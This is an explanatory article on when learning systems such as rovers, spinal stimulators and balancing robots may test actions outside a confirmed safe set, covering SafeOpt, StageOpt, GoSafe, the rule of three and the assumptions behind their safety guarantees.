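# When May an Autonomous System Take Exploratory Actions Outside Its Confirmed Safe Set?

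## What a confirmed safe set is, and what it means to leave it

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some errors do serious or lasting damage. Examples include a robot learning to balance, a medical device searching for the right setting for a patient, and doctors raising the dose of a new drug. In each case the learner starts with a few options that are safe but probably not very good, and the best option may be one that nobody has tested. A learner that never tries anything new will not improve, but testing a new option may cause the harm that the safety rules exist to prevent.

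Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The field had its great successes in board games and video games, where a program that makes a disastrous move loses only that game and can start another, but a helicopter that crashes can't be reset.

### The basic terms

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses the example of a rover collecting rock samples on an unfamiliar part of Mars. The *state* is the situation the rover is in, here the map square where it stands. An *action* is something it can do there, such as driving to the next square. A *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An *exploratory action* is one it takes at least partly to learn what the action does. Driving onto a square to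 measure the slope counts, even if there is also a rock there worth collecting.

A *safety constraint* is a condition that must hold at all times. Murali and colleagues write it as g(s) ≥ h, where g(s) is a safety score for state s and h is the threshold. The rover does not know g beforehand. It gets noisy measurements of g at the places it visits and has to estimate g everywhere else.

Without measurements, the rover could not certify any move as safe, including its first. Someone therefore has to supply a *seed set*, a small set of states or actions accepted as safe before exploration begins. Nearly all work in this area assumes a seed set, and *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) compares this to the safe end states that control engineers have long assumed. In robotics, the seed set usually comes from a simulation or an engineer's knowledge of the machine,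 and an error in it casts doubt on everything later certified from it.

The *confirmed safe set* is whatever current evidence and stated assumptions show to be safe at a chosen confidence level. It starts as the seed set, and *expansion* means adding to it as evidence comes in.

An action outside this set is unconfirmed, but not necessarily dangerous. The rover's algorithm therefore keeps two sets of squares. The pessimistic set holds the squares that meet the safety threshold even on the worst plausible reading of the data. The larger optimistic set holds every square that could still turn out to be safe. Only squares outside the optimistic set count as unsafe with high probability, and the algorithm drops those from the search. Squares in the optimistic set but not in the pessimistic set are undecided, and early on they make up most of the map. Some of them are cliffs, and many are unobserved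 flat ground.

### What "confirmed" rests on

Murali and colleagues prove that, for a user-chosen δ, the rover has a probability of at least 1 − δ of satisfying the constraint at every step. If δ is 0.05, the theorem allows up to a 5% chance that the rover breaks the constraint at some step.

That figure holds only under four assumptions:

- The measurement errors average out to zero and are rarely very large.
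- The seed set really is safe.
- The safety score changes between neighbouring places no faster than some known rate.
- The formula that averages nearby measurements ignores anything beyond a fixed distance.

The designer writes the averaging formula and so can make it behave as required. The other three are claims about Mars and the rover's instruments. A narrow crevasse between two flat squares would break the assumption about the rate of change, and this would not show up in the mathematics. The set-up also assumes that the rover knows where each move will put it, which could be false if a wheel slips on sand.

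In practice, the running program often departs even further from the proof. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examined SafeOpt, a popular family of algorithms that expand a safe set by inference from test results. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation had replaced the uncertainty bounds used in the proofs with a rule of thumb, usually a constant multiplier of 2. The guarantee doesn't apply to such programs, and numerical experiments showed that the rule of thumb can lead to safety violations. The bounds in the proofs are also hard to use, because they require a figure for how irregular the unknown function is, and engineers have no reliable way to get one.

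Guessing high doesn't solve this. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper behind those findings, reports that too cautious a figure can leave the algorithm unable to certify any further tests. Someone still has to decide which assumptions are believable for the particular machine.

### Three things people call "going outside"

Researchers use the same phrase for three acts that need quite different justifications.

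An action that a system has never tested can still be inside its confirmed safe set if inference certifies it as safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) describes a method in which a rover drives onto squares it has never visited, but only where a confidence bound (a limit on an unknown quantity that holds with a stated probability if the assumptions are true) puts the square above the safety threshold. The remaining risk is the error probability that the user chose, plus the chance that an assumption is false.

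A system can leave its confirmed safe set by trying something uncertified with a means of recovery in place. This can help when unsafe controller settings separate two groups of safe ones. A learner that expands outward from one group, inferring safety from neighbouring tests, will never find the other, even if the best setting is there. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gets round this by letting a robot run a controller that might well fail. The method monitors the robot's state during the run and, if the experiment goes badly, switches to a *fallback policy*, which is believed to be safe, while there is still time to prevent failure. The evidence has to show that the fallback will work, but the experiment itself can be risky. The method depends on trouble developing visibly and slowly enough to interrupt, so it would not help with a pill that a patient has already swallowed.

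Some methods accept a known chance of harm while a system learns. A child learning to ride a bicycle falls several times, and most parents accept this. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, along with a drilling machine that breaks a few bits while it learns to drill faster. Their algorithm is allowed a fixed number of failures and takes riskier or safer steps depending on how many remain. It does not need a safe seed. They exclude applications such as autonomous driving, where one failure may kill someone. They also observe that where failures do little harm, a method that avoids them all leaves its permitted failures unused and misses better options further away. A *cost budget* generalizes this idea by limiting the total harm, usually on average, that a learner may incur.

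All three look the same to an onlooker, who sees a machine doing something it has never done before. A claim that exploration is "safe" means little unless we know which of the three is happening.

### Why irreversible harm changes the answer

*Irreversible harm* is harm after which the system or the people affected cannot return to their earlier state.

Suppose a known action yields a reward of 1 a day and 1,000 days remain, for a total of 1,000. An untested action would yield 1.5 a day if it is good, for a total of 1,500, and a single trial shows whether it is good. Trying it could therefore gain 500. Let p be the chance that the action is bad and L the loss if it is. Trying it is worthwhile on average when (1 − p) × 500 is greater than p × L, or equivalently when p is below 500 / (500 + L).

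| What a bad trial does | Loss L | Try if the chance of "bad" is below |
|---|---|---|
| Wastes one day | 1 | 99.8% |
| Ends all future payoff | 1,000 | 33.3% |
| Ends all future payoff and does harm worth 100,000 | 101,000 | about 0.5% |

The payoffs and what the learner knows are the same in every row. An action with a 10% chance of being bad is clearly worth trying in the first row, still worth trying in the second, and about twenty times too risky in the third.

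The first limit is so high largely because of the long horizon, where the system risks losing one day for a chance at 1,000 better ones. With only ten days left, the limit falls to 83%. The second row's limit stays at one third however many days remain, because the gain and the loss shrink together. In the third row, doubling the possible gain to 1,000 would raise the limit only from about 0.5% to about 1%. Making a bad trial recoverable would raise it to 99.8%, which is a strong argument for working on fallbacks first.

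This sum allows a large enough benefit to justify harm. Many people reject that, particularly when one party benefits and another is harmed. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* presents the objection that adding up expected benefits allows a large enough advantage to one person to justify any disadvantage to another, and makes no moral distinction between taking a risk oneself and imposing it on someone else. Theories based on duties or rights do make that distinction. So does the Declaration of Helsinki, the code of medical research ethics that the World Medical Association (1964) adopted and has since revised, under which the aim of gaining knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of the individual participant. Laws that protect people from risks they have not accepted work similarly. Under such rules, a favorable sum is not enough to permit a trial, though an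 unfavorable one is still a reason to refuse it.

### How much a clean record proves

A limit of 0.5% is useful only if somebody can tell whether an action's rate of harm is below it. The most common evidence is a run of trials without harm, which statisticians interpret using the *rule of three*. If n independent trials produce no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n.

If each trial does harm with probability q, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The bound is the value of q at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 for small q gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.5% after 600.

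In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from the newly popular keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication has shown only that the complication rate is probably below 5%.

The rule assumes that conditions stay the same, that the trials are independent and that any harm appears in time for someone to record it. Each assumption can easily fail. Six hundred clean runs on a dry road are little evidence of safety on ice. Running one program six hundred times on nearly identical inputs may amount to only a handful of independent trials. For delayed harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, suggests asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the investigators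 looked for harm, how many patients they followed and for how long.

Even when the assumptions hold, people often misread the bound in two ways. One is to apply it to repeated use, when it covers only a single use. An action that does harm 0.5% of the time, repeated daily for 1,000 days, has a better than 99% chance of doing harm at least once. The other is to treat the bound as an estimate. After ten clean trials the exact 95% limit is still 26%, and hardly anyone would offer that as a best guess for an action they had good reason to think harmless. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in a decision calculation for the sake of caution can backfire, and recommends using everything already known about the risk. Drug regulators do use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating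 safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that an unobserved effect can then be listed as more frequent than it really is.

When the possible harm is severe, a worse problem is that each trial risks causing it. If the true rate of harm were 0.5%, 600 trials would cause harm three times on average. Counting clean trials works well for confirming an action whose failures do little harm. Where a single failure is intolerable, most of the confidence has to come from other evidence, or the learner has to be able to undo the trial.

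### Keeping a way back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined safety as the ability to undo a trial. Most exploration methods of the time assumed that some policy leads from any state to any other, so that, in their words, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually." This assumption is usually false because physical machines break. Moldovan and Abbeel instead limited the explorer to policies that would let it return to its starting point with a chosen probability if someone recalled it at an arbitrary moment.

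The explorer needs one return plan that works given what it currently knows. Knowing that either the upper or the lower road leads home isn't enough if it can't tell which. Under this definition, safety is also a property of whole policies rather than single actions. In one of their examples, two policies begin with the same action in the same state, but one keeps an 80% chance of return and the other is certain to end in a state with no exit. Calling that first action "safe" or "unsafe" by itself would be meaningless, which makes it hard to write a simple list of approved actions.

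They tested the idea in simulation on a real height map of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater but couldn't get out. A rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in one, and scored 3,214 on a measure of how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed. A rover that had to keep a 98% chance of return scored 7,680, and one that had to keep a 70% chance scored 35,975. At 100%, the rover could not safely explore at all. These results come from one patch of ground, but some caution helped for a general reason, which is that a learner stops learning once it has trapped itself.

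Checking exactly whether such a policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so the method uses a stricter condition that is easier to check but sometimes rules out trips that would have been fine. Later work, including *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), still adds a state to the safe set only if the agent can return from it to the existing set. Being able to return is not enough, because a rover could crush an instrument and still drive back undamaged. Turchetta and colleagues therefore require that a new state satisfy the safety constraint, be reachable, and allow a safe return.

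## Spinal cord stimulation: extending the safe set by inference from tested settings

Doctors can treat some paralysed patients with electrodes implanted over the spinal cord. A good pattern of current helps the patient move, but a bad one is often painful and can interfere with rehabilitation. An array with 32 channels, each positive, negative or off, allows about 1.9 quadrillion patterns, which is too many to test. The doctor starts with a few that seem tolerable and must infer which untested ones are likely to be tolerable too.

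### One patient and 564 trials

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used an algorithm called StageOpt to choose stimulation patterns, with the aim of improving the grip of a tetraplegic patient (paralysed in all four limbs). The team searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes by brute force. Over 10 weeks, the patient went through 564 trials with a 32-channel electrode, and each trial used one pattern. StageOpt estimated how useful each pattern was from comparisons between patterns, which people often find easier to give than scores.

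The physicians were confident that StageOpt had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. It never chose an unsafe pattern. After about 400 trials, its patterns did better than the best one the physician had picked.

By the rule of three, no unsafe choices in 564 trials puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe choices at about 0.5%. This bound applies only to this patient and assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful because the algorithm deliberately picks patterns similar to ones the patient has already tolerated. The experiment shows that the method can work in a person, but a sample of one patient is too small to show how often it would work in others. The result is compatible with a method that would hurt up to 95% of patients at some point in their treatment.

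The improvement in grip is also hard to interpret. StageOpt assumes that the patient's condition and response to stimulation stay the same throughout, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge. Ten weeks of gripping exercises might well improve a patient's grip, in which case later patterns would score better than earlier ones however they were chosen. A comparison group could have separated the effect of exercise from the effect of choosing better patterns, but there was only one patient.

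### Predicting settings that nobody has tested

StageOpt is a two-stage version of SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Both are *Bayesian optimization* methods, which predict the results of untested settings and use those predictions to choose the next test.

As a simple example, suppose there is only one dial. The patient gives each position a comfort score, and any score below 0 is unacceptable, so the safety threshold h is 0.

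The predictions come from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown function. Its main component is the *kernel*, a formula for how similar the results at two settings should be, given the distance between them. The model uses the measurements so far to calculate a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting x. The confidence interval is μ(x) ± β × σ(x), where the multiplier β controls how cautious the algorithm is.

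Suppose the model starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and is given one measurement y with noise variance v. If k is the correlation between the tested setting and x, then μ(x) = ky / (1 + v) and σ(x)² = 1 − k² / (1 + v). The table uses a measured comfort of y = 0.81, a noise variance of v = 0.01 and β = 2.

| Distance from tested setting | Correlation k | Mean μ | Interval μ ± 2σ | Floor from the slope rule |
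|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.23 | 0.9 | 0.72 | −0.17 to 1.61 | 0.14 |
| 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −1.33 to 2.14 | −0.58 |

At a distance of 0.23, the model predicts a comfortable result, but its interval extends below 0. The Gaussian process alone therefore can't certify that setting.

The last column comes from an extra assumption, that comfort never changes faster than some maximum slope L (*Lipschitz continuity*). If comfort at a tested setting is at least ℓ, then comfort at a distance d from it is at least ℓ − L × d. SafeOpt certifies a setting when this lower bound is at or above the threshold.

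With a maximum slope of 2 and the table's lower bound of 0.6, the floor at distance d from the tested setting is 0.6 − 2d. This is at least 0 when d is at most 0.3, so one test certifies every setting within 0.3 of the tested one.

The algorithm can now test the setting at 0.3. If the lower bound there is 0.4, the safe set extends another 0.2, to 0.5. If it is 0.05, the set extends by only 0.025. The steps get shorter as comfort approaches the threshold, as a careful doctor would want, and first-in-human drug trials similarly work up from tolerated doses. But the rule is reliable only if comfort never falls faster than the assumed slope. If comfort can actually fall at a rate of 3, the setting at 0.3, which SafeOpt certified as safe, could have a comfort of −0.3.

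SafeOpt also never withdraws a certificate. It intersects each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones, so the lower bounds never fall and the safe set never shrinks. This makes sense if the function is fixed, but if a patient's tolerance fell over ten weeks, a pattern certified in the first week would stay certified.

### Choosing the next test

SafeOpt only ever tests certified settings. It looks for two kinds that are worth a test.

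- **Expanders** might enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt checks what would happen if the true value were at the top of the interval. The tested setting in the table has an upper bound of 1.00, which would certify everything out to 0.5. Since the set currently ends at 0.3, testing that setting again could pay off.
- **Maximizers** might be the best setting. Their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound anywhere in the safe set.

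From these candidates, SafeOpt picks the one with the widest confidence interval, because it has the most to learn there.

StageOpt first tests expanders until their intervals are narrower than a chosen tolerance or a set number of trials has passed. It then searches the enlarged safe set for the most useful setting, each time testing the one with the highest μ + βσ for usefulness.

Separating the jobs helps when safety and usefulness are in different units, because an uncertainty of 2 points of comfort can't sensibly be compared with an uncertainty of 2 newtons of grip when choosing the next test. It also lets doctors ask the patient only about comfort during the first stage. Sui and colleagues compared the algorithms in simulation, using 30 random combinations of safety and usefulness functions in each of several set-ups. StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found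 good settings sooner.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues proved in 2015 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tests meets the safety constraint and the algorithm identifies, after a finite number of tests, a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. The user chooses δ. StageOpt has similar guarantees for each of its stages.

The safety half of the proof is by induction. The seed set is safe by assumption. If every setting certified so far is safe and the true values lie inside the confidence intervals, the slope rule can only add safe settings. The argument therefore depends on the intervals containing the true values, which requires β to be large enough.

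In the 2015 paper, the multiplier on the standard deviation is the square root of 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where t is the number of tests, γ measures how much those tests could reveal about the function, and B bounds the function's complexity. After ten tests, with δ at 0.05 and γ at only 1, the multiplier is over 200. In the table above, that would widen the interval at the tested setting to about ±21, and the algorithm could not certify any new settings.

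Nobody could use a multiplier of 200 in a clinic. Mathematicians later found much tighter formulas, but by then programmers had settled on constants such as 2, 3 or 4.

### Safe regions that the method never reaches

SafeOpt expands outward from its seed set, so it can't cross a painful stretch of the dial, however narrow, to reach comfortable positions on the other side. The floor ℓ − L × d falls steadily with distance, so any test that certified a position beyond the painful stretch would also certify the painful positions in between, which can't happen if the assumptions are correct. Adding more dials sometimes opens a way around, but not always. This limit also applies to StageOpt, so when the physicians judged that it had found the whole safe region, their judgment was most authoritative for patterns connected to the starting ones. StageOpt would not have found a comfortable family of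 patterns on the far side of painful ones. Reaching such a family takes a different approach, such as GoSafe's use of a fallback.

For a patient in pain or at risk of injury, giving up those distant patterns may be reasonable. The downside is a treatment worse than the best possible one, and the patient can still try other approaches later.

### The number that users don't have

The more serious problem is B, a bound on the function's *RKHS norm* (for reproducing kernel Hilbert space), which measures how complicated the function is relative to a particular kernel.

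For example, a kernel might give two settings a correlation of 0.9, which means their results are expected to be similar. If both have a comfort of 1, the simplest function through the two points has a norm of about 1.03. If one has a comfort of 1 and the other −1, the norm must be at least 4.47, because a sudden change between similar settings requires a larger norm.

Measurements alone can't supply the bound, because the norm of the simplest function that fits them is only a minimum for the true norm. If a patient has tried only gentle patterns, the data look smooth and that minimum is low. A sharp rise in pain just outside the tested region would make the true norm higher, but the algorithm couldn't detect it until it tested a setting there.

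Theorists understand the norm well, and for some kernels they can write it as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, but that doesn't give engineers a usable number. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* measured what happens when people guess that number. It ran SafeOpt on an artificial function 10,000 times from random safe starting points under each of three rules for β.

| How the program set β | Runs that broke the safety constraint |
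|---|---|
| Constant value of 2 | 2,862 of 10,000 |
| Modern formula, with the norm set wrongly at 2.5 | 1,338 of 10,000 |
| Modern formula, with the true norm | 0 of 10,000 |

The function was designed to have a norm of 10. In the modern formula, β is always larger than the norm, so the commonly used value of 2 was less than a fifth of what the theory required. When the formula used the true norm, it allowed up to a 1% chance of failure, and no failures occurred.

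The figure of 2,862 comes from one function. In a companion experiment with 100 random functions, the true function fell outside the β = 2 interval in an average of 2,727 of 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. A spread that large means that the shortcut fails most of the time for some functions and hardly ever for others, and users cannot know beforehand which kind they have.

The shortcut has a good record on real robots, and the paper accepts that it can work in practice. Engineers can try a few values of β on a robot, break something cheap and settle on a value that works. But SafeOpt is meant for cases where this kind of trial and error isn't allowed.

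If the spinal cord experiment's software used a shortcut, as Fiedler and colleagues believe all earlier implementations did, its 564 clean trials are evidence for the shortcut in one patient and don't test the theorem.

### Relying on the slope alone

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes to address this problem by removing the Gaussian process from the safety decision. Its algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), certifies settings as safe using only the maximum slope L and a limit E on the size of any measurement error.

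Suppose a test gives a comfort of 0.8 and measurements are never off by more than E = 0.2. The true value is then at least 0.6, and with a slope of L = 2 the safe distance is again 0.3. In general, LoSBO certifies a setting at distance d from a tested setting with result y when y − E − L × d is at or above the threshold. If L and E are right, the certified setting is certain to be safe, with no failure probability δ.

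The Gaussian process still helps choose which certified setting to test next. If it is wrong, the search may be slow but not unsafe. Users can therefore adjust β freely, even mid-run. In simulations on several types of function, LoSBO also found better settings than SafeOpt with a modern formula. There is no proof that LoSBO will explore well, and its designers suspect that it gets stuck on some unusual functions.

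An engineer often knows how sensitive a machine is to a change in its settings, so a maximum slope is easier to defend than an RKHS norm. The slope can still be hard to find, because measuring it requires tests that would already have to be safe. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, argue that estimating the slope is about as difficult as estimating the norm. For spinal stimulation, a doctor may have a good sense of how quickly pain rises with the strength of the current. It is much less obvious what the maximum slope between two electrode arrangements would be, or even how to measure the distance between them.

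### Estimating the complexity from data

Tokmak and colleagues still used the norm and tried to estimate it during the search. After each test, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates the norm of each. It discards the largest norms, up to about 80 of them, and uses the largest remaining one as the bound B. A neural network makes a separate estimate, which can raise B but not lower it, and B never falls from one test to the next.

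The estimate was too low for two of the 200 artificial functions checked. The team then compared the algorithm with SafeOpt on a function whose true norm was 5. With a guess of 25, SafeOpt was too cautious to find the best setting in the available time, and with a guess of 1 it made unsafe tests. The new algorithm found the best setting safely. It also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum over 30 rounds without an unsafe experiment.

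The accompanying theorem has two limitations. With the settings used in these experiments, it gives 99% confidence only that the chance of a completely safe run is at least 89%. The more important limitation is that the proof assumes the norms of the real function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The team admits that nobody has access to the process that generates real functions. If real machines show abrupt changes more often than the random functions do, the estimate will be too low in the cases that matter most. The method therefore replaces a guess about B with a guess about which kinds of function are typical, though the new guess at least responds to data. A 2024 forerunner by some of the same researchers assumed that the random functions' average norm was higher than the true norm, and it did not prove that the search itself was safe.

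As late as May 2026, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler wrote in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that they knew of no earlier method for estimating the norm that was both reliable and theoretically solid. Tokmak had led the 2025 work, and Fiedler had led the critique of SafeOpt. Their method measures the function on finer and finer grids. The norm of the simplest function that fits the measurements rises with each grid, and recent mathematics describes how quickly it should level off. The method fits a curve to these rising norms and extrapolates to the final value.

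The estimates are very accurate. For one sine wave with a true norm of 21.192, the method's direct estimate was 21.190 and its estimated upper bound was 21.288. The paper describes these upper bounds as always above the true norm, but one in its results is slightly below, at 4.49873 against 4.49880. This shows that a curve fitted to a finite number of points can't give a strict guarantee.

This method can't help with a patient, however. It needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid over the whole range, with up to 513 points for one dial and 6,561 for two, and every point must be safe to test. The method suits jobs such as replacing a slow controller with a fast approximation, where engineers can query the slow controller on a computer as often as they like.

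### When each action changes the situation

A doctor can switch a stimulator directly from one certified pattern to any other, but a rover has to cross the ground between two locations. Murali and colleagues therefore combine the slope rule with the requirement for a safe way in and back out. They also replace the Gaussian process with a simple weighted average of nearby measurements, because the computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

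The paper tests its method on a map of real Martian terrain, treating slopes steeper than 29 degrees as unsafe, which rules out about a sixth of the map. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. The new method had no safety violations and the earlier one had one, a difference too small to mean much. The paper also reports 1,979 certified states for the new method and 674 for the earlier one, but the first figure can't be a count of different squares, because the 40-by-40 map has only 1,600. The new method takes more measurements than the earlier one, and it still assumes that the rover never slips.

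*Safe Stochastic Explorer* deals with robots that slip. Its method takes as given the probability of each possible outcome of a move, and it certifies a move only if the places where the robot might end up are safe too. In one simulation, the robot went where it intended only 35% of the time. In all 80 trials, the method reached the goal without a violation, while an earlier method that ignored slipping broke the safety constraint in 65% of trials.

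In a harder simulation with continuous movement, the method reached the goal in 70% of runs and broke the constraint in 7%. When the program was allowed to lower β a little each time it got stuck, those figures rose to 88% and 10%. The researchers mostly blame the violations on poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. The rival method broke the constraint in about half of the runs.

They also had a real robot arm push its way between cans of different weights. It knocked none over in either of the arrangements they showed, while an arm that headed straight for its goal toppled cans in both. The method still has the problem that Fiedler and colleagues identified, because it depends on prior knowledge to set the maximum slope or tune the Gaussian process. With several movable objects, it also loses its guarantee of a safe way back, since a can that moves may block the route.

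### A looser rule for a later patient

*Multidimensional Bayesian Estimation for Deep Brain Stimulation Using the SafeOpt Algorithm* (Cooper and Netoff, 2022) describes a later medical test of SafeOpt, on a simulation of deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that uses electrodes in the brain. With three settings to adjust, SafeOpt found the best combination in about 30 tests, as quickly as an ordinary search and with far fewer bad results. Cooper and Netoff considered 30 tests feasible for a real patient. The simulation used realistic measurement noise, but its designers chose the function that SafeOpt had to learn.

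Sui's group later returned to the clinic with a much more permissive rule. *High-dimensional Optimistic Safe Optimization with Projection to Distance-preserving, Quasi-physical Spaces* (Yi, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes its use in a patient with no voluntary leg movement. The group thought SafeOpt's caution would waste too many tests in such a large space of patterns. SafeOpt allows a pattern only if μ − βσ for safety is above the threshold. The new algorithm requires only that μ + βσ be above it, so a pattern is allowed if it has a reasonable chance of being safe. They report using a multiplier of 1 in the clinic. If that is the multiplier in the safety rule, a pattern could qualify with only a 16% chance of being safe according to the model.

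They defend the looser rule by arguing that most patterns are harmless and that the bad ones cause short-lived side effects such as mild pain. The patient scored the pain, and clinicians could refuse any pattern that looked unsafe before it was applied. The rule also lets the algorithm jump to safe regions that SafeOpt could never reach.

The algorithm beat a human expert by about 10% at selectively activating a hip muscle needed for walking. After a few months of optimization and training, the patient could walk with a frame while bearing full body weight. Clinical constraints ruled out a double-blind comparison. The paper doesn't report how many patterns were painful or how many the clinicians refused, so readers can't tell how much the algorithm, rather than the people watching it, kept the patient safe.

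## A balancing robot: testing unconfirmed controllers with a fallback ready

SafeOpt picks a setting, runs it and finds out afterwards whether it did harm. A balancing robot gives more warning, because a bad controller (the formula that turns sensor readings into motor commands) tips the pole over gradually, and for a moment a better controller could still catch it. Baumann and colleagues designed GoSafe to switch to a fallback controller in that moment, so it can test controllers that SafeOpt's outward expansion would never reach.

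### Learning where a rescue would work

A fallback is useful only if the robot switches to it in time. GoSafe therefore certifies pairs of controllers and starting states. For a balancing robot, the state includes the pole's angle and speed. A pair is safe if running the controller from that state never breaks a constraint. The *recoverable region* is the set of states that appear in at least one certified pair, because from each of them the robot has a controller that should keep it within its constraints.

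To certify new pairs, GoSafe extends the slope rule. If a known pair has a safety margin of at least ℓ, another pair qualifies when

ℓ − L₁ × (change in controller) − L₂ × (change in starting state) ≥ 0,

where L₁ and L₂ are the maximum slopes. (The full rule also subtracts a small allowance for rounding states to a grid.) Suppose the margin is 0.6 and the slopes are 2 and 1. A controller that differs by 0.2, started from a state that differs by 0.1, uses up 0.5 of the margin and still qualifies.

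The search has three stages.

1. **Ordinary safe search.** The robot always starts from its usual state, and GoSafe works just like SafeOpt. This stage adds controllers that are similar to known safe ones.
2. **Expanding the recoverable region.** The robot also starts from other states, but runs only certified pairs. This stage mainly adds states from which a known controller can recover. It can also connect two groups of controllers that looked separate, if the controllers between them are safe from an easier starting state.
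3. **Global search.** The robot starts inside the recoverable region and runs an uncertified controller, usually the one with the most uncertain outcome. If the state reaches the edge of the region, GoSafe switches to a controller certified for that state. If the run finishes without a switch, the new controller joins the safe set, and GoSafe goes back to the first stage to explore around it.

Starting with the global search would waste most of the trials, because the recoverable region would still be tiny and the robot would leave it almost at once.

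A controller may be good even if GoSafe cuts its trial short, because it might have steadied the pole a moment later. GoSafe therefore records where it stepped in, and if the recoverable region later grows past that point, the controller becomes eligible for another try.

### What happened to the pendulum

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a pole hinged to the arm upright. The test is hard because the pole falls quickly and the motor can't push it directly. GoSafe adjusted two numbers, which set how strongly the motor responds to the angle of the pole and to the angle of the arm. Both angles had to stay below 90 degrees.

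The team ran 20 trials of ordinary safe search and 100 trials to expand the recoverable region, then started the global search. GoSafe cut most of the global trials short. Eventually one controller ran to the end, which revealed a second safe region. The best controller there performed slightly better than the best one in the first region. The pole never dropped in any run of the whole procedure.

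For comparison, the team ran a method called expected improvement with constraints. It favours controllers that are likely to be both better and safe, but it has no fallback and no limit on failures.

| Method | Trials | Failures | Best controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe search alone | 20 | 0 | Slightly worse |
| GoSafe | 120, plus the global search | 0 | Best |
| Expected improvement with constraints, first run | 28 | 10 | Similar to GoSafe's |
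| Expected improvement with constraints, second run | 18 | 7 | Similar to GoSafe's |

The safety rule accounts for only part of the difference in speed. The team gave the comparison method a model in which performance varies more smoothly from one controller to the next, so that it would explore faster.

GoSafe has a safety theorem like SafeOpt's, but the experiment took the usual shortcut of fixing β, in this case at 3. In the paper's notation, the intervals extend √β standard deviations each way, so if the program followed that notation, they extended only about 1.7 standard deviations.

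The pendulum also had a wide safety margin. GoSafe switched to the fallback whenever its lower bound on the pole's distance from the 90-degree limits fell below 1 radian, and even a perfectly upright pole is only 1.57 radians from them. A margin that wide leaves room for considerable error in the confidence bounds. It probably also explains some of the interrupted trials.

### When a fallback can be trusted

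GoSafe can prevent harm only if the harm develops slowly relative to how often the system measures its state. The pendulum experiment took 50 measurements a second, while robots typically take 1,000. A pole falling at 5 radians a second turns about 6 degrees between measurements at the slower rate and about 0.3 degrees at the faster one. The fallback must be able to recover from whatever happens between measurements. If a controller snapped a gear in its first millisecond, the damage would be done before GoSafe had a new measurement to react to.

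The robot also has to measure everything that affects what happens next. It needs the pole's velocity as well as its angle, because a pole at a given angle may be rising or falling. If a motor is overheating and the sensors don't detect it, a fallback that worked yesterday from the same angle and velocity may not work today.

The fallback must work from every state where the robot might need it, including states that only an unusual new controller would produce. The fallback itself must also be safe. A driverless car's fallback manoeuvre has injured a person. Switching off the motors is a sensible fallback for a robot arm near a wall, but it would make a drone fall.

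The last condition affects performance rather than safety. GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best controller only if that controller's path stays inside the recoverable region. Suppose the best controller steadies the pole by first swinging the arm further out than any known controller can recover from. GoSafe will interrupt it every time, so no trial will show that it works. GoSafe can reach safe regions that SafeOpt can't, but only through states from which a known controller could recover.

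### From a pendulum to a robot arm

GoSafe has to explore the space of possible states as a grid. With 20 values per dimension, a three-dimensional state needs 8,000 grid points and a six-dimensional state needs 64 million. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) describes more than three dimensions as already difficult, which rules out most real robots.

Their version drops the separate stage for exploring states. If a controller takes an arm safely from A through B to C, it will also be safe when started at B, however the arm got there. The controller used in a safe run can therefore serve as the fallback for every state the arm passed through, without a separate test. This argument works only if the measured state captures everything relevant, and only for constraints that apply moment by moment, such as distance from a wall. It fails for harm that accumulates. For example,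 a motor's total heat might stay below the limit in each half of a run but exceed it over the whole run.

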